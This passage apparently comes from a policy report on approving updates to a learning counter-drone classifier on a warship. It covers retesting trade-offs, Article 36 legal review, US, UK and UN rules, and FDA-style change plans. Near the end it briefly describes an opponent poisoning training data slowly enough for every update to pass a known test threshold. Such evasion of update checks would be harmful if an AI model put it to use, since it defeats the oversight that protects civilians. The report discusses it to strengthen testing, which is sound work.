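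In the invented timetable for the ship's updates, testing and approval take five days. The ship meets about 14 new drones a day and mislabels all of them until the update arrives, so the delay adds roughly 72 mislabeled drones.

Suppose that one update in ten makes the system wrongly recommend firing at 1 in 500 light aircraft, and that nobody notices for 30 days. At 48 light aircraft a day, a bad update causes about 2.9 wrong recommendations, or 0.29 per update on average. Even if testing caught every bad update, the delay would be worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation did at least 250 times as much harm as a missed drone.

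This favours skipping the tests, but only because it assumes that bad updates are uncommon and fairly mild. Engineers can check this only by testing updates. If they stopped, they would no longer find out whether their retraining method had become less reliable or an opponent had poisoned the data.

The two sides could also agree on more than they do, because some tests cause almost no delay. Running a new version on the 2,000 recorded light aircraft takes minutes and has a 98% chance of exposing a fault that affects 1 in 500 aircraft like those in the recordings. There is little reason to skip this test, even in an emergency. It is harder to decide when an update also needs new recordings, live trials or another decision by senior officials.

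### Legal review of a changing weapon

The material-change question also arises in international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modified weapons as well as new ones.

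Article 36 does not define "new". The 2006 guide to legal reviews from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts weapons as new if they are modified after passing a review. If every retraining counted as a modification, lawyers would have to review every version. A more practical reading is that an update requires a new review only if it could change the facts the lawyers relied on.

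One of those facts is whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target, since the law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. For a weapon that chooses targets with a classifier, the answer depends on test results. Suppose a lawyer approves the armed drone because it almost never confuses light aircraft with drones over open sea. A new paint scheme would not affect that conclusion, but retraining the classifier or sending the drone to a busy coast could.

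Under the September memo, lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, so they can wait for the test results before the ten days begin. But if engineers issued a new version every night and each review took ten days, about ten versions would always be under review. If a weapon changed itself every minute, lawyers could realistically review only the learning rule and its limits in advance.

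### Declarations, British rules and the UN talks

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a non-binding American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed. It says that governments using self-learning or continuously updating military AI should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. The wording is close to that of Directive 3000.09, and it does not specify how much a system can change before it needs a new approval.

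The clause's effect depends largely on what counts as a critical safety feature. If the term covers only the off switch, the height limit on firing and the boundary of the patrol area, all three could work perfectly while the classifier became worse at recognizing light aircraft. The clause protects civilians from such errors only if governments count correct identification as a critical safety feature and can measure it after each update.

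In 2021 the ICRC, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, recommended stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This criterion applies whether or not a weapon learns. A weapon that rewrote its own target recognition during a mission could easily fail it, but a frozen model can also be unpredictable in unfamiliar surroundings. A weapon that only re-estimates one number within a fixed range may be quite predictable.

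Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes teams responsible for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, including after it is approved for service. Like the American manual, the directive relies on the people who run each project to recognize when a change has weakened the original evidence.

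Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed "evolution" as one characteristic of unacceptable autonomous weapons, meaning that they learn from their surroundings and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations. A classifier that gets better at recognizing drones would probably not meet this definition. China also describes unacceptable weapons as impossible to stop once started, so most practical designs would fall outside its definition.

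The negotiators' mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, so one on weapons that learn could not be in force by the end of 2026 even if the conference adopted it.

### Civil rules for aircraft and medical devices

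Civil regulators distinguish more clearly between learning before use and learning during it. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Regulators can assess learned AI as a fixed version, but learning AI needs continued assurance while it is in use. European aviation guidance from the same year also focuses on models that do not change in flight.

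The FAA's distinction corresponds to the one this report makes between systems that learn between missions and systems that learn during them. It makes responsibility clearer, because someone has to submit each new version of a learned system. But it does not settle how much retesting a small update needs.

Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and each version passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

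A company could use such a plan to retrain software that finds tumours, using scans from more hospitals. The FDA approves in advance how the company will collect the scans, what scores the software must reach and what happens if it falls short, but does not examine each retrained version before release. The device must keep its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to turn a tumour detector into software that chooses treatments.

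### A change plan for the ship's classifier

Directive 3000.09 does not appear to rule out a similar plan for weapons. A modified weapon does not need a new senior review if the earlier approval covers it, so officials could include a range of future changes in that approval. Engineers would still have to run the tests that Section 3 requires, and lawyers would have to review the plan.

An invented plan for the ship might look like this:

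| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new tracks with the same labels and measurements |
| Changes that need a full review | New labels, new measurements or more authority to fire |
| Data | Analysts confirm every label, and an independent team keeps the test tracks |
| Pass mark | No recommendation to fire at any of the 2,000 recorded light aircraft, and at most 200 negative flips compared with the approved version |
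| Release | A silent trial, then a few ships, with the approved version kept on board |
| If an update fails | The ship keeps its current version, and officials decide what to do |

The plan would block the update from the previous section because it introduced 300 negative flips, even though it raised accuracy from 95% to 96%. Blocking it would be reasonable because the crew would not expect the new mistakes. Officials could still release the update after training the crew.

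The new, slow drones are a harder case. Accepting the extra false alarms on gulls would break the limit on negative flips, and the plan does not permit adding propeller measurements. Either solution would need a full review unless the engineers had foreseen the problem and included propeller measurements in the plan. Adding a "balloon" label would also need a full review.

The plan would therefore speed up routine updates, such as retraining for the autumn migration or for more types of light aircraft, and leave officials more time for unusual ones. It would help much less after a surprise, when the navy most needs a fast update. In that case, officials could issue an interim approval based on the quick tests, with an expiry date and limits on where the ship may use the new version.

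Medical plans also rely on conditions that are rare in combat. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later with a biopsy or by following the patient, while a ship's crew may never learn what a track was. The FDA is independent of the manufacturers, whereas a military approves its own weapons. Medical devices also rarely face an opponent trying to defeat them. In combat, an opponent who knew the pass mark could plant misleading data slowly enough for every update to pass. Keeping the pass mark secret would make this harder, but outside experts could not then check whether it was strict enough.

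If a system learns during a mission, officials would have to approve a range of possible versions instead of a retraining procedure. This is feasible if very little can change. Suppose the ship's system may adjust only its average drone speed, and only between 40 and 60 metres per second. Testers could run the recorded tracks at many settings across that range, and the system could stop adjusting and alert the crew at either limit. They could not do this for a classifier that can change all 5 million of its parameters, because there would be far too many combinations.
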